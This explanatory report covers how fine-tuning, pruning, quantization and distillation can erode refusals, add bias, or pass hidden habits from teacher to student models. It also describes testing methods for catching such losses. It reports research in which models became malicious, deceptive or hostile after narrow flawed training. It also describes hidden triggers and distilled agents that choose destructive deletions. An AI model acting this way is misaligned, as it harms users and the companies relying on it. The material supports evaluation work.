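Asif and Amiri designed RefusalGuard to keep refusals intact during tuning. The program first finds the few directions in the untuned model's internal state that are most closely tied to refusing. It then freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the internal state instead, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\overline{\lVert P\delta \rVert^2}$$

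where δ is an edit, *P* keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bar marks an average over the edited positions and the training examples. Edits in other directions cost nothing, so the model can still learn the task.

The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA after training on harmless data. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MedQA contains medical questions, and OpenOrca is a general set of instructions.

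| Training data and model | Unsafe replies, LoRA (%) | Unsafe replies, RefusalGuard (%) | Task accuracy, LoRA (%) | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 39–46 | 5–7 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 34–39 | 4–5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| MedQA, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 33–38 | 4–5 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 35–40 | 5–6 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

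RefusalGuard prevented most of the unsafe replies but lowered accuracy on the task by about 2 to 4 points. Much of the improvement in safety seems to come from the penalty itself. In a separate test on Llama, the model gave unsafe replies 41 per cent of the time after the same kind of edits without a penalty. A moderate penalty cut this to 12 per cent and lowered the usefulness score by only 0.9 points.

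The tests with harmless data cover only two fairly small models and compare RefusalGuard only with LoRA. The main experiments, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, used ten harmful training examples, which is a different problem from the one most companies face. Asif and Amiri did not measure how often a protected model refuses harmless requests, or whether the protection survives quantization. Oddly, models scored higher on GSM8K by exact match than by accuracy, although Asif and Amiri describe exact match as the stricter measure. A company would need to repeat the test on its own model, and it can't use RefusalGuard if it tunes through an interface that doesn't give access to the model's internal state.

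### Broad misbehaviour after training on flawed data

In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on narrow but flawed data gives harmful answers even to ordinary requests, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals gives them in response to harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. After they fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, the models gave malicious advice, expressed hostility to humans and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Roh and colleagues give the rate as up to 50 per cent of cases.

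The apparent purpose of the flawed data affects how much broad misbehaviour it causes. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That paper traces the misbehaviour to a few directions in the model's internal state that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them during training lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects made the misbehaviour worse.

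Other kinds of flawed data can produce it too. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it unrelated questions and had another model score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 100. On questions with pictures, the average score rose from about 1 to 71. On text-only questions it reached only 41, and with a smaller LoRA addition it stayed near 1, so a text-only test could have missed most of the damage. These averages use the worst of three replies to each question, so they are higher than a user would typically see.

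Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39 when only a tenth of the training data was racist. That figure needs checking, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, which used a smaller LoRA addition and entirely racist data. Further training on harmless answers reduced the misbehaviour but did not remove it.

Later work found the effect less general than early reports implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Most models learned the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. This size threshold is hard to reconcile with the result on a 4-billion-parameter model, but the two studies used different data and measures. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*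 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misbehaviour was uneven across test questions, so the choice of questions can change the reported rate considerably.

These experiments used data that was insecure, racist or otherwise bad. They give no reason to expect a model to turn hostile after training on correctly sorted customer messages, although Guo and colleagues showed that harmless data can still make it refuse less often. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the two effects easier to tell apart by pairing each flawed dataset with a matched harmless one and reporting refusals separately from other misbehaviour. A company's data can also be flawed. If a retailer trains a specialist on past replies in which staff misled customers about their right to a refund, its data partly resembles the insecure code. None of these studies tested that kind of data.

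### Bias after compression

Compression involves no new examples, so it can't teach a model to comply, but it can still change how the model treats different groups of people. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues evaluated compressed language models on fairness, toxicity, robustness and other measures, and found that the effects varied considerably across measures.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, examined one such effect using 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which of them is bad with computers, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "unknown", and one of the two other options fits a stereotype. A model that guesses at random picks the stereotyped answer 33 per cent of the time.

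The researchers pruned three models in three ways and asked every question five times. The table shows the results for Wanda, a method that removes the weights with the least estimated effect on the model's calculations. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Stereotyped answers: unpruned → half the weights removed → 70% removed (%) | Perplexity: unpruned → half removed → 70% removed |
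|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 6.5 → 6.5 → 33.2 | 8.9 → 13.1 → 67.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 28.2 → 51.9 → 40.5 | 4.4 → 4.5 → 7.1 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion) | 14.9 → 14.4 → 38.1 | 4.4 → 5.7 → 19.4 |

Removing half of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5 per cent, which many engineers would accept, but the pruned model chose the stereotype far more often than a model guessing at random. The other two models showed no such change at that level of pruning, so the evidence that a small rise in perplexity can hide this bias comes mainly from one model.

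Rath and Maliakkal put more weight on the results with 70 per cent of the weights removed. Between 48 and 59 per cent of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer now did so at least once. But a model that had simply begun to guess would do the same. Five independent guesses would include at least one stereotype on

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

of questions, and five identical guesses on 33 per cent. The observed figures lie between the two, and the overall rates at that level are mostly close to chance. The models had plainly stopped recognising that they lacked information, which is a serious fault, but it isn't clear that they had acquired new prejudices. A company also has little reason to accept the risk, since on the Apple hardware the researchers used, the pruned models were no smaller and no faster.

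Quantization causes a less visible change. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, quantized ten models in five ways and compared each answer with the uncompressed model's. On one of their 13 tests, 21 per cent of replies switched between biased and unbiased, although average bias did not change significantly. On BBQ and another test, 13 to 14 per cent of answers changed. As with other decision flips, uncertain answers changed most, and 4-bit models changed four to six times as much as 8-bit ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

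Rath and Maliakkal compare their 48 to 59 per cent with this 21 per cent and suggest that pruning is categorically riskier, but the two figures measure different things. Theirs counts previously unstereotyped questions that drew a stereotyped answer in any of five attempts, while the 21 per cent counts single replies that changed in either direction.

The flips also affected groups differently. Bias worsened by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and improved by up to 14.1 per cent for others. Suppose the retailer's sorter wrongly flags 50 in 1,000 messages as fraud, whether or not the customer writes fluent English. After compression, it wrongly flags 60 in 1,000 from customers who write broken English and 40 in 1,000 from the rest. If the two groups are the same size, the overall rate is still 50 in 1,000, and only a separate count for each group would show the difference.

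### Specialists that rarely receive harmful requests

One reply to the evidence on refusals is that most specialists rarely need to refuse. A model that reads delivery complaints inside a company's own software, for example, will get few requests for help with a crime.

This is a good argument when software restricts the output to a fixed list. The retailer's sorter can only name a queue, so it can't explain how to make a weapon, whatever a customer writes. The same is true of the home-care specialist that answers yes or no about each caregiver. The software has to impose the restriction, though, because a model that has only learned to write one of four labels can still write something else when it receives an unusual message.

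The argument is weaker for a specialist that writes replies to customers, because even rare harmful requests add up at high volume. If one message in 100,000 is a harmful request and the company handles 10 million messages a month, the specialist will receive about 100 harmful requests a month. At the rates Guo and colleagues measured for Llama, it would give about 6 unsafe replies to these before tuning and about 45 after tuning with LoRA on 5,000 examples. A separate filter on requests and replies could catch many of these, but a company that moves from a hosted general-purpose model to a small model on its own servers may have to supply that filter itself.

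A shared internal model like T-Tech's can receive almost any request from staff. Other internal specialists read emails, web pages or uploaded documents written by outsiders. If such a specialist can also issue refunds or change records, an unsafe response could be an action, which a filter that checks only text might miss.

Bias can matter even where refusals don't. The home-care specialist only answers yes or no, so it can't write anything offensive, but its answers help decide which caregivers get offered work.

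## Habits and faults passed from teacher to student

When a company distils a specialist from its original model, the student can pick up the original's habits and faults along with its skill at the task. The company can find some of these, such as a bias against messages in broken English, in the original's saved answers. Habits that leave no visible sign in the data are much harder to find.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

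Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, reproduced the effect on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They instructed a teacher model to favour one animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed the instruction and any visible trace of it, then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then favoured the same animal more often when asked about animals. When the instruction made the teacher malicious, up to 30 per cent of the student's replies were malicious.

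Shared weights, which explain forgetting, can also explain this. Suppose again that a model has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both starting at 1. How often it mentions owls depends on *w*₂, and the numbers it writes depend on *w*₁ + *w*₂. Someone tunes a teacher to mention owls more by raising *w*₂ to 2, which also raises the sum from 2 to 3 and so changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts at (1, 1) and trains on those numbers moves both weights equally and ends at (1.5, 1.5). It now writes the teacher's numbers, but it also mentions owls more often, because its *w*₂ has risen half as much as the teacher's. In another developer's model, the numbers might depend on *w*₁ and a third weight, so learning them would not change *w*₂.

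For small changes, a similar result holds whatever the training data. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student, and let *J* describe how the outputs on some prompt respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*δ. A student that takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

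$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\,\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ. A student with a different starting model has a different *J*, so the overlap is not guaranteed.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, an instruction had changed the teacher's behaviour while its weights stayed the same. They therefore measured how much more probable each sequence *r* was with the instruction than without it:

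$$G(r) = \log p(r \mid \text{owl instruction}) - \log p(r \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

The average of *G* over the sequences that the teacher writes under the instruction is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. If the instruction raises the chance of a 7 from 10 to 12 per cent, the average gap is only about 0.002 per number, which is too small to notice in one sequence but adds up over thousands. A student built on the same model has the same gap on these sequences, so learning to write them tends to make it behave more as if it had received the instruction.

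To test this, the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each. The groups' average gaps correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the students had moved toward the trait after 200 steps. The correlation was only 0.05 to 0.27 for single examples and single steps, though averaging over a group removes noise, which would by itself raise the correlation. The students' final behaviour followed the gap clearly in the Qwen model but only weakly in the Llama model.

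Penalizing movement toward the trait cut malicious replies from 29.6 to 6.5 per cent, but a company can do this only if it already knows which trait to look for. Transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student were different models. This is somewhat reassuring for companies, because a small specialist seldom starts from the same weights as the original model.

### Teachers tuned to accept or avoid harm

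Habits can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting model when the training data consists of ordinary worked answers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tuned two copies of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. In one scenario, a change carries a 2 per cent chance of injury. One copy learned to hold the change back until the risk was gone, and the other learned to go ahead. A third copy learned neutral habits, such as how to write dates, and a fourth was left untuned.

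The researchers measured the effect of the tuning with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between its goal and people's safety. For instance, it may have to decide whether to adopt a new routing system that would halve delivery times but carry a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. *Harm avoidance* is the share of such cases in which the model picks the safer option. It was 56.3 per cent for the harm-avoiding teacher, 24.9 per cent for the harm-accepting teacher and 50.6 per cent for the untuned model. The tuning did not significantly change general knowledge or refusals.

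All four versions then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 on science and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained small students on one teacher's worked answers at a time. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

| Student | Before distillation (%) | Untouched teacher (%) | Harm-accepting teacher (%) | Harm-avoiding teacher (%) | Gap between the last two (points) |
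|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 | 23.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B is an earlier model from the same family as the teachers, but Ministral comes from Mistral and Granite from IBM, so the habit passed between separately developed models. Tang and Yen call this *imprinting*. The two largest gaps in the table come from the first of three training runs. The other two runs gave smaller but still large gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 points for Granite.

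An accuracy test would not have revealed the difference, because students of the two tuned teachers scored within 2 points of each other on science questions held out of training. Comparing a student with the small model it came from could also mislead. Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before. Learning from the untouched teacher's answers improved them much more, and the fault is visible only in that comparison.

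The harm-avoiding teacher also passed on some excess caution. When only property was at risk, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 93.5 per cent of the time before distillation from this teacher and 85.4 per cent afterwards.

Imprinting was weaker with a second pair of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These teachers differed by 27 points in harm avoidance, close to the Qwen pair's 31, but the gaps between their students were only 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The researchers did not isolate the reason.

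Two standard refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, showed no consistent difference between students of different teachers. Qwen2.5-7B complied with about 21 per cent of HarmBench requests after learning from any of the three Qwen teachers, compared with 12.5 per cent before. This increase resembles the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. A company could therefore run a refusal test and still miss a willingness to accept harm that the student picked up from its teacher.

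### Where the habit sits in the answers

At about 2 per cent of positions in the worked answers, the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token that appears there, but its counterpart would choose a different one. The researchers call these *divergence tokens*. They retrained the students with those positions left out of the loss, and trained other students with the same number of random positions left out.

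| Positions left out | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B (points) | Gap, Granite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

For Granite, leaving out the divergence tokens removed more than half the gap. The reduction for Qwen2.5-7B is less certain, because one repeat run with no tokens left out produced a gap of 18.7 points. A good part of the habit remained in both models.

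A person reading the answers would be unlikely to spot the divergence tokens. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting marks, and words such as "the", "with" and "how", and none of the top forty for either teacher concerned harm or safety. The same word could be a divergence token in one sentence and not in another. Finding them also requires two versions of the teacher with opposite habits, which a company won't normally have.

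Rewriting the answers did not remove the habit either. Tang and Yen had each of the three small models paraphrase them, and in every combination of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. The rewriters also shifted the students' behavior, so a company that cleans up its training data with another model is in effect adding a second teacher. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the untouched teacher's answers, it became 18.6 points more harm-avoiding if Granite had paraphrased them, but 14.5 points less if Ministral had.

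In another experiment, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only supplied probabilities for scoring them. The habit still passed to the students, with a gap of about 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Granite.

*Preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies (here, the safer one), only partly repaired the students. It raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher stayed 12.8 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 7.0 points (Granite) below students of the untouched teacher. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 replies from a safety dataset, harm avoidance fell below 8 per cent in all four students that the researchers tried to repair, and compliance with HarmBench requests rose to at least 60 per cent. A company therefore has to test a repaired student again, even when the repair data looks safe.

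### A habit of deleting things

An inherited habit can lead a specialist that acts on a company's systems to destroy data. Dang, Xie and Younis (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, 2026) made a teacher by tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files or generating a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "remove" and "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

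The students faced 100 tasks in which they could delete something but didn't have to, such as handling a suspicious file. In the first test, the student wrote a single plan. In the second, it could look up information before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. Two comparison students learned from teachers without the habit. One teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

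| Model | Destructive action first, single plan (%) | Destructive action first, with lookups (%) | Episodes ending in destruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The form of the data caused part of the increase in the single-plan test. The teachers wrote very short plans, and students that copied this form committed to an action at once, sometimes a destructive one. When the students could investigate first, the comparison students behaved almost like the untuned model, but the student of the deleting teacher still chose a destructive action first in a quarter of cases, 20 percentage points more often than the student of the reversible-action teacher.

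The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. The 35.5 per cent figure is the average of three runs, at 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent. Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans, and it removed only one of 1,200, a plan that used a tool for purging records. After this removal, the student in the mildest run chose destruction first 27.8 per cent of the time instead of 8.8. Removing one destructive example should not make a model more destructive, so the increase is best read as a sign of unstable training. A company that finds little wrong with one student can't assume that a retrained version will be as harmless.

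It is unclear how the habit passed from teacher to student. The keyword filter removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained may have carried information about the habit. Checking plans individually could not detect this. However, the habit also passed between models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the plans.

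Transfer to another model family was weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destruction first 25.5 per cent of the time, up from 16.2 per cent before distillation, but in one of its three runs the rate was only 3.6 per cent. When the prompt forbade destruction, the students still complied in at least 97 per cent of trials in nearly every configuration, so a company can reduce the risk by stating what the specialist must not delete.

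The number of options in a test strongly affects whether it reveals such a habit. With one harmless alternative, the untuned model chose destruction 77 per cent of the time and the student 83 per cent, a small difference. With five alternatives, the untuned model chose destruction 9 per cent of the time and the student 50 per cent. The student's scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics changed little.

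### Broad traits and rare ones

Distillation doesn't pass on every trait equally. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad trait with a rare one. The broad trait was knowledge the teacher gained from tuning on a benchmark, and the rare one was a tendency to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger. They trained students on either the teacher's text or its output probabilities.

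The benchmark knowledge passed from teacher to student through text, in some cases even through number sequences. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 0.6-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 per cent before distillation. It scored 56.3 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher tuned on ARC's training questions, and 47.4 per cent after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher that had not been tuned on them. Larger students that already scored well on ARC gained almost nothing. On GPQA, a harder science test, the small student scored only 1.5 points higher with the tuned teacher's numbers than with the ordinary teacher's, a difference too small to mean much.

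Students hardly picked up the conditional refusal from text. The teachers refused at least 98.5 per cent of requests containing the trigger, but students trained on their text refused 1.7 per cent on average, about the same as before distillation. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5 per cent on average and 85.5 per cent at most. Dang and colleagues tuned a teacher to delete only after a certain phrase, and its students also did not acquire the habit, although the teacher's training may have been too weak to pass it on.

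A broad trait slightly changes the teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, so it leaves a trace in most of what the teacher writes. A conditional trait barely changes ordinary text, but it can leave small differences in the probabilities of tokens that the teacher almost never writes. The probability loss preserves more of the teacher's uncertainty, so it can also pass on more of the teacher's hidden faults. Mansurov and colleagues trained most of their students only once and used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not hold for other training runs or larger models.

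By the same reasoning, a student may not inherit a useful but rare behaviour. Suppose the retailer's original model refers a customer to a person whenever a message contains a legal threat. If the saved answers include no replies to such messages, a student trained on them will probably not learn to refer those customers.

### Teachers that nobody altered

In most of these experiments, researchers altered the teacher to give it a strong habit. The results show that a habit can pass to the student unnoticed, but not how often an ordinary commercial model passes on a harmful one.

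Tang and Yen's results give some evidence that unaltered teachers pass on habits. Students of the untouched Qwen3-32B avoided harm more often than students of the untouched Mistral model, by 14 to 19 percentage points for the three small models. The teachers differed in the same direction, with Qwen3-32B at 50.6 per cent and the Mistral model at 36.8 per cent. The choice between these two ordinary teachers clearly mattered, but their answers also differed in other ways, so the gap may have other causes.

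*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the actions of ten coding agents trying to fix real software problems. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work. Oderinwale used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much two agents' patterns of action differed, with 0 meaning identical patterns and 1 meaning patterns with nothing in common. The divergence was 0.25 between this student and its teacher, 0.52 between generations of the same model family, and 0.53 between runs of one model in two different harnesses (the software that gives an agent its tools). Creating a file and then immediately running a test was the sequence that most distinguished both student and teacher from the other agents.

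This comparison covers only one pair of models, and running both in the same harness probably made their actions more alike. It also lacks the Qwen model before tuning. The student had trained on records of exactly such actions, so the transfer was not hidden. Still, a company that distils an agent to raise its success rate should also expect to get much of the teacher's way of working, including any wasteful or risky steps.

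Searching the training data for harmful content can't establish what a student has inherited. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous cases, where a habit can show up. Testing the teacher first is worthwhile because a company may choose a different teacher if it finds a fault, and because closely copying a faulty teacher is no advantage. The student needs its own test because how much it inherits varies widely with the pair of models and the training run.

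How much of this applies to the retailer depends on which of the original model's outputs it saves. The students in these studies learned from worked solutions, plans, general answers or long number sequences. A single choice among four queues carries at most two bits of information, which leaves far less room to pass on a hidden trait, though none of the studies tested training on labels alone. If the retailer also saves the original's explanations, or trains a specialist to write replies and issue refunds, its data will be much more like the data in these studies.

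## Comparing the two models before deployment

An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of the problems described so far, from lost refusals to inherited habits. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, blames a step that researchers tend to take without noticing. They see that a student matches its teacher's score and conclude that it has kept the abilities behind the score. Wang, who is not the Wang of the home-care study, calls this the *retention assumption*:

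$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\Rightarrow\; c_i(S)\approx c_i(T)$$

Here *m* is the main score, *S* the student, *T* the teacher, and *c_i* any other ability the intended use depends on, such as passing a case to a person when needed. The left side does not imply the right side.

Wang measures the loss of an ability *c* as the average difference between the two models on the inputs where that ability matters:

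$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_c}\left[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\,\phi_c(S,x)\big)\right]$$

*D_c* stands for those inputs, φ_*c* for what the tester records about each model's output, and *d_c* for the distance between the two records. Suppose the retailer collects 300 out-of-scope requests and records whether each model passes them to a person. The original passes on 255 and the specialist 186. The original alone passes on 75 requests, and the specialist alone passes on 6. The models therefore differ on 81 of 300 requests, a loss of 27 per cent. The 81 include the six requests that only the specialist handled correctly, so the retailer also has to record which model was right. Wang accepts that some differences are corrections and wants them listed separately.

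The paper reports no experiments of its own, but the logical point does not depend on any. It collects earlier findings that student models kept their scores while losing calibration, robustness or other abilities, including the doubtful 285 per cent figure for distilled code models.

### A loss statement for the retailer

Wang recommends choosing a few *preservation targets*, the abilities that the specialist must keep for its intended use. For an assistant in a high-risk field, these might be calibration, abstention and staying within scope, which the company would test on incomplete or ambiguous cases. If the model must refuse harmful requests, the company would test it with unsafe requests that are hard to recognise and harmless ones that sound alarming. For an agent that uses tools, the company would test how it recovers from a failed attempt.

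The *Distillation Loss Statement* is a short form that records these choices, the results and the losses the company accepts. Wang designed it for papers on distillation, but it works equally well for a model that a company has fine-tuned or compressed. It sets no numerical limits, because a calibration gap that is harmless in a toy classifier could be unacceptable in a medical assistant. The retailer therefore has to choose its own limits, and it should do so before testing so that it can't set each one just below whatever the specialist achieved.

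The table shows a completed statement for the retailer's sorter, with invented results.

| Item | Retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Sorts English customer messages into four queues or "none of these", which sends the message to a person |
| Main score | Share of messages sent to the right queue |
| Other abilities that matter | Catching fraud, recognising out-of-scope requests, giving the same answer when only the wording changes |
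| Preservation targets | Accuracy less than 2 points below the original's; misses fewer than 1% of fraud messages; passes on at least 80% of out-of-scope requests; changes at most 3% of answers after rewording |
| Stress tests | 300 fraud messages, 300 out-of-scope requests, 500 messages with one rewording each |
| Observed and unmeasured losses | Accuracy 1.0 point lower, but a loss of 2.04 points is still plausible; no fraud missed; passes on 62% of out-of-scope requests (original: 85%); changes 2% of answers after rewording; Polish not tested |
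| Accepted losses and corrections | Can't explain its choices or draft replies; corrects the original's habit of sending shoe sizes to delivery |
| Deployment implication | Keep the original for now, add real out-of-scope requests to the training data, and test again on new messages |

### Building the test set

Most of the test set should be recent messages that were not used to train the specialist. The retailer could train on messages sent up to the end of June and test on messages from September, which would show how well the specialist performs after a few months of change. It should also keep some customers out of the training data altogether. If a customer's messages appear in both sets, the specialist may have learned that customer's wording or recurring complaint, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new customers.

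A random sample contains too few of the rare messages where mistakes do the most harm. If 1 per cent of messages concern fraud, 2,000 random messages will include about 20. A specialist that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14 per cent of fraud. The retailer therefore needs an additional group, or *stratum*, of fraud messages from past cases, and should report the results for that group separately.

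Adding these messages to the main test without adjustment would distort the overall score. Suppose the specialist is right on 95 per cent of 1,700 ordinary messages and 80 per cent of 300 fraud messages. The plain average is 92.8 per cent. Weighting the groups by their share of real traffic gives

$$0.99 \times 95 + 0.01 \times 80 = 94.9\%$$

The test set also needs a stratum of out-of-scope requests, preferably real messages that staff had to redirect, because people asked to invent such requests often write ordinary ones. If users can type freely and the specialist writes replies or takes actions, the test should also include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and instructions hidden in messages. If the specialist can only assign messages to queues, the test needs only the hidden instructions of these three.

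### Rewording messages with CheckList

CheckList, a widely used method for testing reworded inputs, was introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and borrows from software testing. The tester lists the language abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or coping with typos, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, while a *directional test* changes an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

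Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They also tested two open models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned for the same task. The table shows how often each failed.

| Test | Commercial services (%) | BERT (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 6–10 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
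| Replace a person's name | 2–15 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a place name | 7–21 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 37–42 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 90–100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

On the standard benchmark, BERT scored 92.7 per cent and RoBERTa 94.8. Nobody could have told from those scores that BERT would fail most sentences of the last kind and RoBERTa few of them. The models are old, so current ones may well do better on these sentences. But CheckList also helped a team responsible for a commercial service find new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively. In a separate study, practitioners using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Racharak et al. (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, have since applied software-testing methods to language models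 that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

The retailer could replace names and order numbers, add typos, and check that the queue stays the same. It could also add "and I never placed this order" and check that the probability of fraud rises. A minimum functionality test might use sentences such as "The size is fine, but the parcel never arrived", which belongs in the delivery queue.

Invariance tests need no labelled answers, so they are easy to run in large numbers. But a model that sends every message to billing would pass them all, so their results should be read alongside accuracy. Ten rewordings of one message also provide much less information than ten separate messages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

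### Testing the version that will run

The retailer should run the original and the specialist on the same items, using the prompt template, software, hardware and quantization of the live system, because the setup can affect accuracy. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Amazon researchers Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured an average accuracy of 17.7 per cent for a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, compared with 57.2 per cent for the 16-bit version. A spot check with different serving software showed a much smaller loss, and the researchers attribute most of the drop to a bug in the software they first used. A company that deployed the 4-bit model in the faulty software, after testing only the 16-bit version or the same 4-bit file in other software, would have found the problem only after release.

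Settings outside the model file can also matter. Kübler and colleagues kept the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 16 bits but used 8 bits for its attention calculations and its stored record of the text so far. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain.

The retailer should also test a simple baseline, such as a word-counting classifier like those that beat Khan and Tiwari's decision model. If the baseline scores as well as both language models, either the retailer needs neither model or the test is too easy to distinguish between them. The retailer should also run the original model several times to measure how much its results vary when the model itself hasn't changed. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a run or changed only the hardware or serving software, 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of answers switched between right and wrong.

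### Working out the loss

Suppose the retailer tests both models on 2,000 ordinary messages with these results:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 1,750 | 90 |
| **Original wrong** | 70 | 90 |

Of the 2,000 messages, the original gets 92 per cent right and the specialist 91 per cent. The specialist gets 90 messages wrong that the original gets right, and 70 right that the original gets wrong, so exactly one model is right on 160 messages, or 8 per cent. Only these 160 affect the difference in accuracy, which is (90 − 70)/2,000, or 1.0 percentage point.

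Another 2,000 messages would give a slightly different answer. Let *p_b* be the share of messages lost, *p_c* the share gained, and *n* the number of messages. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_b + p_c - (p_b - p_c)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.045 + 0.035 - 0.01^2}{2000}} \approx 0.0063$$

or about 0.63 points. A one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the loss is therefore

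$$1.0 + 1.645 \times 0.63 \approx 2.04 \text{ points}$$

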